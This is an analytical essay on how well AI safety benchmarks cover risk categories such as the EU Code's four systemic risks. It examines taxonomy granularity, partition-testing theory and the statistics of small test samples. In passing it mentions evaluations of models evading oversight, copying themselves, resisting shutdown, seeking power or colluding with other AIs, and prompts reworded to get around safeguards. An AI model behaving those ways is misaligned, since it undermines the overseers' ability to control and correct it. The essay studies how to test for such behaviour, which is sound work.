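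Experts then took a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from every benchmark, and marked which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities each question tested. Prandi and colleagues compared three language models' labels with the experts' labels, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. They used Gemini to label the whole corpus.

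Across the benchmarks, 104,640 questions were labelled as testing a tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact), 56,249 as testing discriminatory bias and 36,258 as testing unreliable performance. Because MMLU is so large, Prandi and colleagues also calculated each label's share of every benchmark and averaged the six shares. The averages are 61.6% for hallucination, 31.2% for unreliability and 17.2% for bias, so bias drops from second place to third. Five of the 22 components have no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

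The researchers decided which components could plausibly contribute to each of the four risks, then added up the questions for those components. The last two columns of the table show the components closest to each risk.

| Systemic risk | Questions credited to it | Share of corpus | Closest components | Questions on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
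| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | 3,396 | 1.7% | CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Cyber offense | 1,595 | 0.8% | Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Evading oversight, self-replication, automated AI research | 0 |

Hallucination and bias questions make up 94% of the questions counted under harmful manipulation, which makes the category look thoroughly covered. The questions about the capability to manipulate number 642, or 0.33% of the corpus. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping, which is a much weaker claim than saying that anyone has tested for manipulation.

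The 88.2% is the share of all questions in the corpus that have a relevant label, which is also not coverage in any of the senses defined above. If someone added a million good questions about cyberattacks, the figure for manipulation would fall to about 14%, even though every existing test would still be there.

The same counts also give coverage itself, which depends on the taxonomy level and the threshold. The next table uses arbitrary thresholds of 100 and 1,000 questions.

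| Level | Rule for counting a category as covered | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 systemic risks | At least one question | 4 | 100% |
| 22 components | At least one question | 17 | 77% |
| 22 components | At least 100 questions | 12 | 55% |
| 22 components | At least 100 questions that mostly test what the label names | 10 | 45% |
| 22 components | At least 1,000 questions | 6 | 27% |

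The fourth row excludes two components, based on Prandi and colleagues' own reading. The ability to process several media, such as text and images, has 9,502 questions, but most of them only describe a picture or diagram in words. Misalignment with human intent has 813 questions, which mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A stricter reader might also exclude hallucination, since 83% of its questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination.

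### How much the study can support

The five zeros apply to six benchmarks, mostly tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The corpus has no dedicated evaluation of dangerous capabilities. It omits SecureBio, even though the researchers' own list of tests that developers use includes it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported it. The researchers also left out coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, although programming skill surely matters for automating AI research.

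Dedicated tests do exist. Li, Fung and colleagues list six benchmarks for autonomy and control. One, RepliBench, published in the same year as Bench-2-CoP, has 86 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Another includes more than 100,000 trials testing whether models resist being shut down. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists evaluations for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among those that developers have reported.

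Prandi and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say they chose the benchmarks that companies most often disclose, and that confidential testing by outside organizations only confirms how little the public can check. This is a fair defense of the corpus, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that "we lack any standardized method" to detect abilities such as self-replication. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre more cautiously describes safety benchmarks for the four risks as still in development.

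The labels are also less certain for rare categories than the kappas suggest. By Gemini's counts, a sample like the experts' had about a one in 20 chance of including any of the 17 CBRN questions. The agreement scores therefore reflect common labels, such as bias, and don't measure how well the model recognizes a question about nerve agents. The zeros are still plausible, because none of the six benchmarks was designed to test whether a model can evade oversight or copy itself.

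Another result looks like an artifact. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and none in the other five benchmarks. It also labeled 1,852 of the exam's questions as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of unreliability, so it probably gave all three labels to mostly the same questions. Prandi and colleagues attribute the result to the exam's forward-looking design, but a quirk in how Gemini labels questions seems at least as likely. These labels make up more than half of the CBRN total.

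Double counting matters less. A question can have several labels, so the 171,846 is a count of labels, and some questions must be counted more than once. Counting only the most common relevant label in each benchmark (bias in BBQ, hallucination in the other five) includes each question at most once, and the total is still 156,864, or 80% of the corpus.

The decision to classify hallucination and bias under manipulation matters far more. The Code doesn't fully map its components to its four risks, so the researchers had to construct a full mapping. Manipulation's share falls from 88.2% to 5.6% without those two components, and to 0.7% if the misleading multimedia questions are also removed.

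The final Code only weakly supports their choice. The European Commission defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Getting an exam question wrong does not fit this definition. Bias fits slightly better because the definition mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, but BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the facts are ambiguous, not whether it exploits anyone.

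For loss of control, the Code's text is more helpful. It lists several possible sources of the risk, and most of them match the components that Prandi and colleagues picked. The exception is deception, which they counted only under manipulation. Adding the 642 deception questions would raise loss of control from 0.4% of the corpus to 0.8%.

The final Code also has a slightly different list of components, with 14 capabilities and 10 propensities compared with the study's 13 and 9. It includes the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, which the study lacks. It also separates misalignment with human intent from misalignment with human values, which the study treats as one propensity. Calculating the new nominal coverage would require relabeling the corpus, but it must lie between 17 and 19 of the 24 components, or 71% to 79%, compared with 77% in the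 study.

Prandi and colleagues describe the components as things that providers must evaluate. The Code itself lists them, non-exhaustively, as potential sources of risk for providers to consider when they identify risks. It adds 13 others, including the number of users and the level of human oversight, which nobody could test by asking a model questions. Having a benchmark for every component is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with the Code.

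### A dashboard for the same four risks

For a public dashboard from September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues started from the risks and looked for suitable tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), they linked public benchmarks to specific harms and those harms to the Code's four risks. They gave 18 models 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Because the published wording may have been in the models' training data, they based the scores on reworded versions of each item and on simulated situations in which a user makes the same request.

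All four risks now have tests chosen for them, including direct requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and with hacking, so Bench-2-CoP's tiny numbers for those risks no longer describe all the public tests. But the coverage is very uneven. Counting only the tests that the dashboard grades, harmful manipulation has eleven, cyber offense three, CBRN two and loss of control one.

That one test consists of multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power or resources, preserve itself, or join other AIs against its human operators. It touches on collusion, one of the empty components in Bench-2-CoP. But a model's stated preferences are weak evidence of what it would do, and the test doesn't require the model to copy itself, get past a monitor or carry out AI research. Counted across the four risks, the dashboard's nominal coverage is 100%, but several of the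 Code's main sources of loss of control remain untested.

The eleven manipulation tests have the opposite problem. They include asking models to name a country's role models, rate political leaders and comment on limits to human rights. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) describes an earlier scoreboard by the same group that graded models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and socially harmful actions, and much of the new manipulation category covers similar topics. Only a few tests directly check whether a model will manipulate people, such as one that casts it as a persuader with an unethical goal. As with Bench-2-CoP, a broad label makes manipulation look better covered than it is.

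The overall scores also depend on whether each risk or each test gets equal weight. The published figures match a simple average of the four risk scores, each of which is the average of that risk's tests. On this basis xAI scores 59.6 and the Chinese developer Z.ai 59.3, where higher is safer. If all 17 graded tests counted equally, Z.ai would lead by 53.1 to 50.6, because manipulation, where it does better, has 11 of the 17 tests and would make up that share of the total rather than a quarter.

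One of the dashboard's two other settings switches between the average score and the worst case, which counts only the model's lowest score on each item across all its reworded and simulated versions. Emmerson and colleagues found that scores fell by 14 to 37 points under the worst case. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B, small models from Meta and Google, both average 72.4 after rounding, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. The averages don't show that the Meta model is much easier to sway by rephrasing a request. Some of the drop comes from the calculation itself, because the lowest of several scores can't exceed their average and can only stay the same or fall as evaluators add versions. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of versions.

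The other setting is a slider for how much a model's general capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* a capability score and *w* the chosen weight, the result is:

score(*w*) = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The score depends only on behavior at *w* = 0 and only on lack of capability at *w* = 1. At *w* = 0, a strong, careful model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 60 leads a weak, careless one with *s* = 60 and *c* = 20 by 80 to 60. At *w* = 0.5 it trails by 57 to 69, and the order changes at about *w* = 0.29. One argument for such a weight is that a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The weight resembles the severity weights described above, and its right value is just as uncertain.

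Emmerson and colleagues also checked whether their rewritten items still tested the same harm as the originals. A human rater compared 96 pairs and judged that 83% did. The share was 67% for manipulation items overall and 50% for those that were simply reworded. The samples are small, with eight pairs for each combination of risk and method, but they suggest that manipulation, the category with the most tests, may also have the least valid ones, at least after rewriting.

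The researchers then asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate how well they understood it. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only ten agreed that they understood what it does not represent, and only twelve agreed that they could tell missing measurements from poor performance. An empty row for self-replication under loss of control would make at least one missing measurement hard to overlook.

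## The case for finer categories

People who favor splitting usually give four reasons. A broad category can look well tested even if parts of it have no test items. An average over a broad category can stay high while a model fails badly in one part. Test writers with a long list of narrow topics may look in more places than those with a short list of broad ones. And a bad score for housing decisions is more useful to a developer than a bad score for "legal risks". There is good evidence for the claim about averages but little for the claim about test writers.

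### Missing tests in broad categories

Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench partly because they thought existing benchmarks left out some tests. They merged the category lists of ten earlier datasets of unsafe requests and divided the vaguest categories. They then had GPT-4 sort the requests from those datasets into the new categories, with an "Others" option for any that didn't fit. Four of the researchers read everything under "Others" and decided together whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated this until nobody wanted another change.

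The old requests were spread very unevenly across the categories. Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more than an equal share, while self-harm had about a third as many requests as fraud. Animal-related crimes and violations of personal privacy were also scarce. The researchers removed duplicates and poor items, which left too few requests in many of the 44 categories, so they wrote new ones. Only 26 of the 440 requests in the finished benchmark (5.9%) are identical to earlier ones, though some others are probably rewordings, since the researchers phrased every request as an instruction.

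A tester who files everything under "illegal activities" can have hundreds of requests about fraud and none about cruelty to animals, and the category will still look well covered. No one will notice the gap without dividing the category, at least in a private count.

Such a count doesn't show how many tests each topic needs. Fraud looks overrepresented because it has far more than one forty-fourth of the requests, but the size of an equal share, like a coverage percentage, depends on how the taxonomy divides topics. Testers may also have good reason to write more items about fraud than about animal-related crimes, because far more people attempt fraud. The shortage of self-harm requests is harder to justify because self-harm is so serious, not because all 44 topics deserve the same number of tests.

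A tester can also check a benchmark for gaps against someone else's list. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared three benchmarks with the 45 third-level categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy. HarmBench had items in 12 of the 45 (26.7%), HEx-PHI in 23 (51.1%) and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older datasets, in 32 (71.1%). At least eight categories were missing from all three, including automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity and unfair market practices.

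These percentages measure how well a benchmark fits another group's list. HarmBench has seven categories of its own and HEx-PHI has 11, and each presumably covers its own list completely. Although Zeng and colleagues favor splitting, they made the comparison with 45 categories instead of the 314 they had available, because they thought very fine categories might make it harder to map the benchmarks accurately.

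Many of the gaps the researchers found have little to do with fineness. HarmBench concentrates on catastrophic risks, so splitting its categories further would not produce one for loan decisions. The researchers needed a list with a wider scope to find that gap. Some gaps also matter only to some testers. "Disrupting social order", for example, comes only from Chinese regulations. The scarcity of requests about animal-related crimes is better evidence for splitting, because several of the older datasets already had a heading that covered such requests.

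### Weak spots behind an average

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 200 requests for help with fraud.

| | Investment fraud (180 requests) | Romance fraud (20 requests) | All fraud (200 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 162 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| New version refuses | 171 (95%) | 9 (45%) | 180 (90%) |

The overall refusal rate for fraud is unchanged, but the new version helps with more than half of the romance fraud items. If the two kinds of fraud make up shares *w*₁ and *w*₂ of the items, and their refusal rates change by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the average stays the same whenever *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ = 0. Here, a 5-point rise on the 90% of items about other fraud cancels a 45-point fall on the 10% about romance fraud. The smaller a category's share of the items, the further its refusal rate can fall before the average changes noticeably.

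Real models vary this much inside a category. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each of the 314 leaf categories in AIR 2024. Language models drafted the prompts, and people edited them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote them in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority, and people checked the results. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models on the prompts in 2024 and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. A refusal scored 1, an ambiguous answer 0.5, and substantial help 0, even if it came with a warning. The refusal rate is the share of answers that scored 1.

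Average refusal rates ranged from 15% for Databricks' DBRX Instruct to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Models refused hate speech more consistently than any of the other 44 categories. The 2024 results for the leaf categories were less reassuring.

| Category | Models | Refused more often | Refused less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Many of the 22 | Hate based on age | Hate based on genetic information, gender or occupation |
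| Suicide and self-injury | The 22 in general | Suicide, eating disorders | Cutting |
| Automated decision-making | Claude 3 Sonnet (70% overall) | Social scoring, profiling, insurance (each over 90%) | Housing, employment (each under 20%) |
| Confidentiality | Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | Network intrusion (100%) | Spear phishing, or deceptive messages tailored to one person (50%) |

With so few prompts per leaf, small gaps could easily be due to chance, but a gap between 90% and 20% is unlikely to be. The Gemini scores reflect both the model and Google's safety filter, because the filter blocked some requests before the model answered and the researchers counted each block as a refusal.

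In other categories, splitting added little. Nearly all the models readily gave advice about regulated fields, and most answered about as readily on medicine as on finance or law. One score for the whole category would have been enough for those models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, refused medical questions more often than legal ones.

A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a weakness. One AIR-Bench prompt casts the model as a bank's assistant, supplies a customer's credit score, income and debts, and asks for a decision on a $50,000 loan. Some banks would want the model to answer, perhaps with a recommendation that an employee review the decision, but AIR-Bench scores such an answer 0. Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything may not be ideal and that real systems may include human oversight. The scores for the finest categories showed that Claude 3 Sonnet treated housing decisions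 differently from insurance decisions, but people still have to judge which behavior is right.

Fine categories may also improve grading. GPT-4o graded answers using a separate prompt for each of the 314 leaf categories, so the instructions could explain what counts as help with, say, a loan decision. To check the grades, five of the researchers rated the 22 models' replies to 78 prompts, 1,716 answers in all. Cohen's kappa between their ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86. Zeng and colleagues credit the specific prompts with the improvement over an earlier study, which used one fixed grading prompt for every category and had a kappa of 0.69.

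That comparison isn't controlled, because the earlier study used different requests, answers and raters, any of which could account for the difference. The raters for AIR-Bench were also among its authors. A fair test would have GPT-4o grade the same 1,716 answers twice, once with the fixed prompt and once with the specific ones. Both kappas concern how harmful an answer is, so they don't show whether people can distinguish the 314 categories.

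More recent evaluations also find large differences behind averages, though mostly between broad categories. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% across 20 models and ten domains, with individual scores from 8.7% to 100%. The lowest scores were for sexually explicit content and for privacy and impersonation. Its test for differences between models gives *F*(19, 180) = 1.68, so differences between the models' averages account for about 15% of the variation among the 200 scores (19 × 1.68 / (19 × 1.68 + 180)). The other 85% is variation between domains for the same model, which a ranking by average score leaves out.

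Some of that variation could come from harder questions in some domains, so changes in the models' ranking are more informative than low scores. If the privacy questions were harder, every model's privacy score would fall, but the best model overall would probably still rank first on privacy. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests models in Chinese with requests reworded to get around their safeguards, the ranking changes from one top-level category to the next. A developer who relies on average scores to choose a model for a particular use could therefore pick the wrong one.

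Those two studies support having about ten categories instead of one, but not 300 instead of ten. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) is more relevant to the second choice because it reports results for 11 broad categories and for narrower ones inside them. Models with nearly identical overall rates of unsafe answers failed in different broad categories. Results varied even more in the narrower categories, and some of those differences did not appear in the broad category's score. Part of that extra variation must come from having fewer items in each category, but probably not all of it.

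### Do narrow categories widen the search?

The claims about gaps and averages concern existing test items. Splitters also claim that a finer list leads to better new items, whether written by people or by the language models that now draft most of them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, makes the boldest version of this claim. HaloGuard is a small model that classifies users' requests as safe or unsafe before they reach a chatbot. The developers wrote 46 policies, 29 on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, and divided them into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Language models then generated training examples for each subcategory. According to the report, a language model given a broad instruction returns a few typical cases, so the fineness of the taxonomy limits how much of a risk the synthetic data can cover.

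Narrow subcategories also made it possible to pair each harmful topic with a harmless one. Someone planning an arson might use words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and so might a fire investigator. Trained on both, HaloGuard should learn to consider the user's intent and not just alarming words. A harmless counterpart is much easier to identify for "committing arson" than for "violence". This is probably the best argument in the report for splitting, and it applies equally to test items, since evaluators also want to know whether a model refuses harmless requests.

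The 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks of unsafe requests, against 87.0 for the best competitor, which is nearly nine times its size. (F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) But the competitors also had different training data and mostly different underlying models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories. To isolate it, the developers would have had to train another HaloGuard on the same amount of data generated from a much shorter list.

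Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, used their finer categories only to find unsafe images for training a safety classifier. Their taxonomy has 15 categories of harm and 55 subcategories. Language models expanded each subcategory into ten keyword phrases and more than 150 scene descriptions, for a total of over 8,480 descriptions. Software compared these descriptions with about 238 million candidate images, most of them from the web, and kept the images that matched closely enough. Each image it kept was then labelled with one of the 15 broad categories.

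This seems a sensible compromise. The researchers got the wider search of a fine taxonomy without anyone having to decide which of 55 classes a borderline image belonged to. HaloGuard has a similar design. It learns only 75 labels, and the application that uses it gets a simple verdict and a main category.

Neither paper reports an experiment that changes only the fineness of the categories. Wang and colleagues varied other parts of their method. Grading severity on five levels instead of two gave the largest improvement, and better scoring and more data also helped. They did not train a version with 15 search classes instead of 55.

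Without such an experiment, it is hard to know whether the search's results came from the subcategories or the descriptions. The search used about 565 descriptions for each of the 15 broad categories, and a language model could have written that many directly from each broad category. It might have produced the same scenes or, as the HaloGuard report predicts, kept repeating the obvious ones. Developers can also vary examples without adding topics. HaloGuard varied whether the user asks directly or through a role-play, how much detail the user wants, and whether the answer should be prose or a list. It could have done this with a coarse taxonomy too.

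A proper experiment wouldn't be difficult. Two groups of writers, or two copies of the same language model, would write the same number of test items, one from 15 category names and the other from 55. The evaluators would run both sets on the same models, grade the responses the same way, and count how many different kinds of failure each set found. A third group could work from the 15 names and a list of styles, in case variety of form matters more than variety of topic.

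### What software testers learned about dividing inputs

Software engineers argued about a similar question in the 1980s and 1990s and answered it mathematically. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries some from each, while in random testing the tester draws inputs from the whole set. Most people expected partition testing to be much better because it uses what the tester knows about the program.

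Suppose a program fails on a share *θ* of all inputs. Then the chance that *n* random tests find at least one failure is:

P(random) = 1 − (1 − *θ*)^*n*

If the tester instead divides the inputs into classes with failure rates *θ*ᵢ and runs *n*ᵢ tests in each, the chance is:

P(partition) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − *θ*ᵢ)^(*n*ᵢ)

Take two classes of equal size, one in which the program never fails and one in which it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5%. With 20 tests, the results are:

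| Allocation of the 20 tests | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| At random | 64.2% |
| 10 in each class | 65.1% |
| 18 in the safe class, 2 in the other | 19.0% |
| 2 in the safe class, 18 in the other | 85.0% |

Dividing the inputs into two classes and testing both equally gains less than one percentage point. The tester gains far more by concentrating on the class that contains the failures, but loses even more by concentrating on the other class.

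In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) proved that partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and tests each one, is never worse than random testing if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later extended this to classes of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu report in *Proportional sampling strategy* (2001) that this is the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, wherever a program's failures lie.

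The proof for proportional allocation relies on the fact that a geometric average is never larger than an ordinary average. With random tests, the chance that any one test misses the failures is the ordinary average of the classes' pass rates, which is 95% in the example. With proportional allocation, it is in effect their geometric average, the square root of 100% × 90%, or 94.87%. Proportional allocation is therefore never more likely than random testing to miss the failures. The two methods are equally likely to miss them only if every class has the same failure rate, in which case dividing the inputs has no benefit.

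By the same reasoning, if a tester splits a class further and divides its tests among the parts in proportion to their size, the chance of finding a failure can't go down. The gain is usually small, though, which weakens the case for splitting without limit. Chen and colleagues cite experiments on published programs with planted errors, in which testers divided the inputs into as many equal classes as they had tests. The improvement over random testing was about 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

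Splitting does much better if a class isolates the failures. Suppose again that 5% of inputs fail, but the tester has divided the inputs into 20 equal classes, one of which contains all the failures and nothing else. One test in each class is certain to find a failure, while 20 random tests still have a 64.2% chance. However, a tester who could divide the inputs this way would already know where the failures were.

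Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, reached much the same conclusion from simulations. They varied the number of classes and how uniform the classes were, and random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every case. Partition testing did better when failures were more common in classes that random tests seldom reached. They concluded that its advantage "arises only from increased sampling in regions where failures can occur".

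Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, and all such requests belong to one of 44 equally large categories. A benchmark of 440 random requests has a 4.3% chance of including at least one of them, and a benchmark with ten requests from each category has almost the same chance. If evaluators suspect the right category and draw all 440 requests from it, the chance rises to 86%. The 44 categories are useful only if the evaluators have some idea which one to suspect.

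For most benchmarks, the theorems also don't guarantee results at least as good as random testing. SORRY-Bench gives every category the same number of items, which is proportional only if the categories are equally large. It isn't clear what the size of "fraud" would mean, since people could write endless requests about it. Evaluators could measure size by each category's share of real requests, but then they would hardly test rare and catastrophic risks.

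The way a taxonomy divides risks often determines how many tests each subject gets. AIR-Bench has a similar number of prompts for each leaf, so roughly 42% of its prompts concern discrimination and privacy violations, the two subjects whose leaves come from combining short lists. There may be good reasons to test them that heavily, but the number of prompts comes from how the taxonomy divides them, not from evidence that models fail there more often.

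The comparison with software has limits. The formulas give the chance of finding at least one failure, which matters little when failures are common. If a model fails on 5% of requests, any sensible set of 440 will include some failures, and evaluators will be more interested in how often the model fails and at what. The formulas matter most for rare failures with terrible consequences. Despite their doubts, Hamlet and Taylor thought partition testing was the only way to look for these failures, which people might otherwise discover in use, when it was too late.

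### From a bad score to a repair

Hamlet and Taylor also praised narrow classes as an aid to debugging. In their example, a programmer worries about collisions in a hash table, which happen when a program tries to store two pieces of data in the same place. If the programmer tests collisions separately and nearly all those tests fail, the definition of the class points to the faulty code.

Narrow risk categories can help AI developers in a similar way. Someone at Anthropic who saw only the 70% refusal rate for automated decisions in 2024 would not have known what to change. The scores for housing and employment suggest which examples to add to the training data, or which part of the model's guidelines to rewrite. The HaloGuard report describes a system built so that its developers can trace failures to a subcategory and generate more examples for it.

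But failures are usually labelled by topic, and the topic may not be the cause. A model might agree to make housing decisions because the prompts contain long, realistic profiles, not because they concern housing. *Who Judges the Judges?* combines several methods of attack in each category, so the differences between categories can't be attributed to a single cause. Xie and colleagues separated form from topic by rewriting each of their 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, technical terms and other languages. They found that the form of a request could change a model's answer considerably.

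HaloGuard's developers, for example, found its worst weakness by grouping results by language, which is a facet. The smaller version wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, but 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers traced the problem to thin training data in those languages and concluded that the Indic languages needed more harmless examples. Even with 2,940 subcategories of topic, they could have missed the problem if they had not also recorded each prompt's language.

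Narrow categories are more clearly useful when people disagree about what a model should refuse. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but often has constitutional protection in the United States, and that some developers let their models give legal advice while others don't. With separate categories, each developer can leave out the ones that don't apply. If a benchmark has one score for "illegal activities", a developer who permits some of what it covers can't tell how much of a low score comes from responses they meant to allow.

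It can still be difficult to tell whether a low refusal rate reflects a policy or a fault. OpenAI removed its specific rule on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of the requests in that category. They interpret this as reflecting the new policy. But refusals fell in general, with the average rate across the categories in OpenAI's policies dropping from over 60% to under 40%. The low rate for military requests might be part of that wider decline, and the category's rate alone isn't enough to tell.

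Repairs also make the tests that prompted them less informative. Hamlet and Taylor note that once programmers have corrected every fault of the kind a class was designed to find, passing those tests no longer means much. This is a particular danger for AI developers, who can train a model on examples very similar to the test items. If a model used to approve tenants and now declines to do so, a perfect score on the old housing prompts is weak evidence that it has learned anything general about decisions over people's lives. The developer would learn more from new housing prompts and from prompts about related subjects that the repair did not target, such as school admissions.

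## What finer categories cost in sample size

Every category needs its own test items, which evaluators have to write, run and grade. If they can handle *N* items in total and divide them equally among *K* categories, each category gets *N*/*K* items, so doubling the number of categories halves the number of items for each one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for the resulting uncertainty. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* harmful requests, the 95% margin of error is:

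margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Replacing *n* with *N*/*K* gives 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*K*/*N*), so with *N* fixed, the margin grows with the square root of the number of categories, and four times as many categories doubles it. The formula is valid for items drawn at random from a much larger set of possible questions. Test writers rarely choose items that way, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

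The formula fails when a model refuses every request, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero and so is the margin. Ten refusals in a row obviously don't prove that a model always refuses. As with random tests of software, the chance that a model with a true failure rate of *f* gets through *n* independent items without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

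upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model refuses all ten items in a SORRY-Bench category, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 26%. A model that helped with a quarter of all such requests would still refuse all ten about 6% of the time. With no failures in 18 items the limit is 15%, and with none in 1,000 it is 0.3%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 items without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

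The next table applies both formulas to the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench at each level of its taxonomy, treating all the prompts as independent.

| Categories | Average prompts in each | Margin at a 90% refusal rate | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole benchmark) | 5,694 | ±0.8 points | 0.05% |
| 4 | 1,424 | ±1.6 points | 0.2% |
| 16 | 356 | ±3.1 points | 0.8% |
| 45 | 127 | ±5.2 points | 2.3% |
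| 314 | 18 | ±14 points | 15% |

### When 18 prompts are worth six

The prompts are not independent, however. Test items often come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this clustering in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

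AIR-Bench's rewritten prompts form clusters too. Zeng and colleagues started from 5 to 10 base prompts per leaf and added a dialect version and an appeal-to-authority version of each. The total of 5,694 prompts is divisible by three, which implies 1,898 base prompts, or about six per leaf. If a model always treats the three versions alike, 18 prompts provide as much evidence as six, and the upper limit on the failure rate after no failures is 39%. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, the 18 prompts count as about 18/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 9, and the limit is 28%.

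The extra versions are still useful. Zeng and colleagues meant them to be harder to refuse, so a model that refuses all three has passed a tougher test than one that refuses a plain request. But three wordings of one loan application give little evidence of how the model would treat a different applicant.

Very large gaps are unlikely to be chance even under the most pessimistic count of independent prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal rates, for example, were under 20% for housing and employment decisions, against 89% overall. If each leaf had only six independent prompts and the model's true refusal rate were 89% everywhere, the probability of it refusing at most one of the six would be less than one in 10,000 for a given leaf, and about 3% for at least one of the 314 leaves. Two such leaves in the same broad category are very unlikely to occur by chance, though a gap between 90% and 70%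 easily could.

### AILuminate's 12 hazards

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 1,000 hidden prompts for each of 12 hazards. If a model has no failures on a hazard's 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, assuming the prompts are independent. Spreading the same 12,000 prompts over 314 categories would leave 38 in each and raise the limit to 7.5%. Independence is again doubtful, because the three companies that supplied the prompts could write some of them as variants of a single "seed", as long as the variants were not essentially the same prompt. If every seed had produced five prompts that models treat alike, the limit for each of the 12 hazards would be 1.5%.

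A system's score is the share of its responses that a group of language models judges to violate the benchmark's standard. A score of 0.1% or less earns the grade "Excellent". The other grades depend on a reference score, which comes from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A score of at most half the reference score is "Very Good", up to 1.5 times is "Good", up to three times is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, mostly from 2024. Twelve were Very Good or Good, and none was Excellent.

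Even 1,000 prompts are few for such a strict top grade. To be graded Excellent on a hazard, a system can have at most one violation. A system with a true violation rate of 0.2%, twice the permitted rate, would meet this limit 41% of the time. The relative grades are also uncertain. If the reference has 20 violations on a hazard and another system has 28, the ratio is 1.4 and the system is graded Good. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 2.5, treating the two sets of responses as independent, so the correct grade might be Fair.

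These calculations cover only the error from the choice of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues also list random variation in a system's answers and mistakes by the judging models, which they consider the largest source of error. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges also flag many harmless responses. They acknowledge that the resulting error band can span several grades, but argue that the reference models suffer from the same bias, so much of it cancels out. It doesn't cancel out for the Excellent grade, which has an absolute threshold. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe system would score 1%, ten times the limit, however many prompts it answered.

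The 12 hazards are also very broad. "Nonviolent crimes" includes labor trafficking, fraud, arson, drug production, illegal firearms and hacking, and "violent crimes" ranges from genocide to cruelty to animals. "Indiscriminate weapons" covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. Suppose its 1,000 prompts are split evenly among these five types. One system gives two bad answers about each type, and another gives ten about biological weapons and none about the rest. Both give bad answers to 1% of the prompts and get the same grade, though the second gives bad answers to 5% of the biological prompts.

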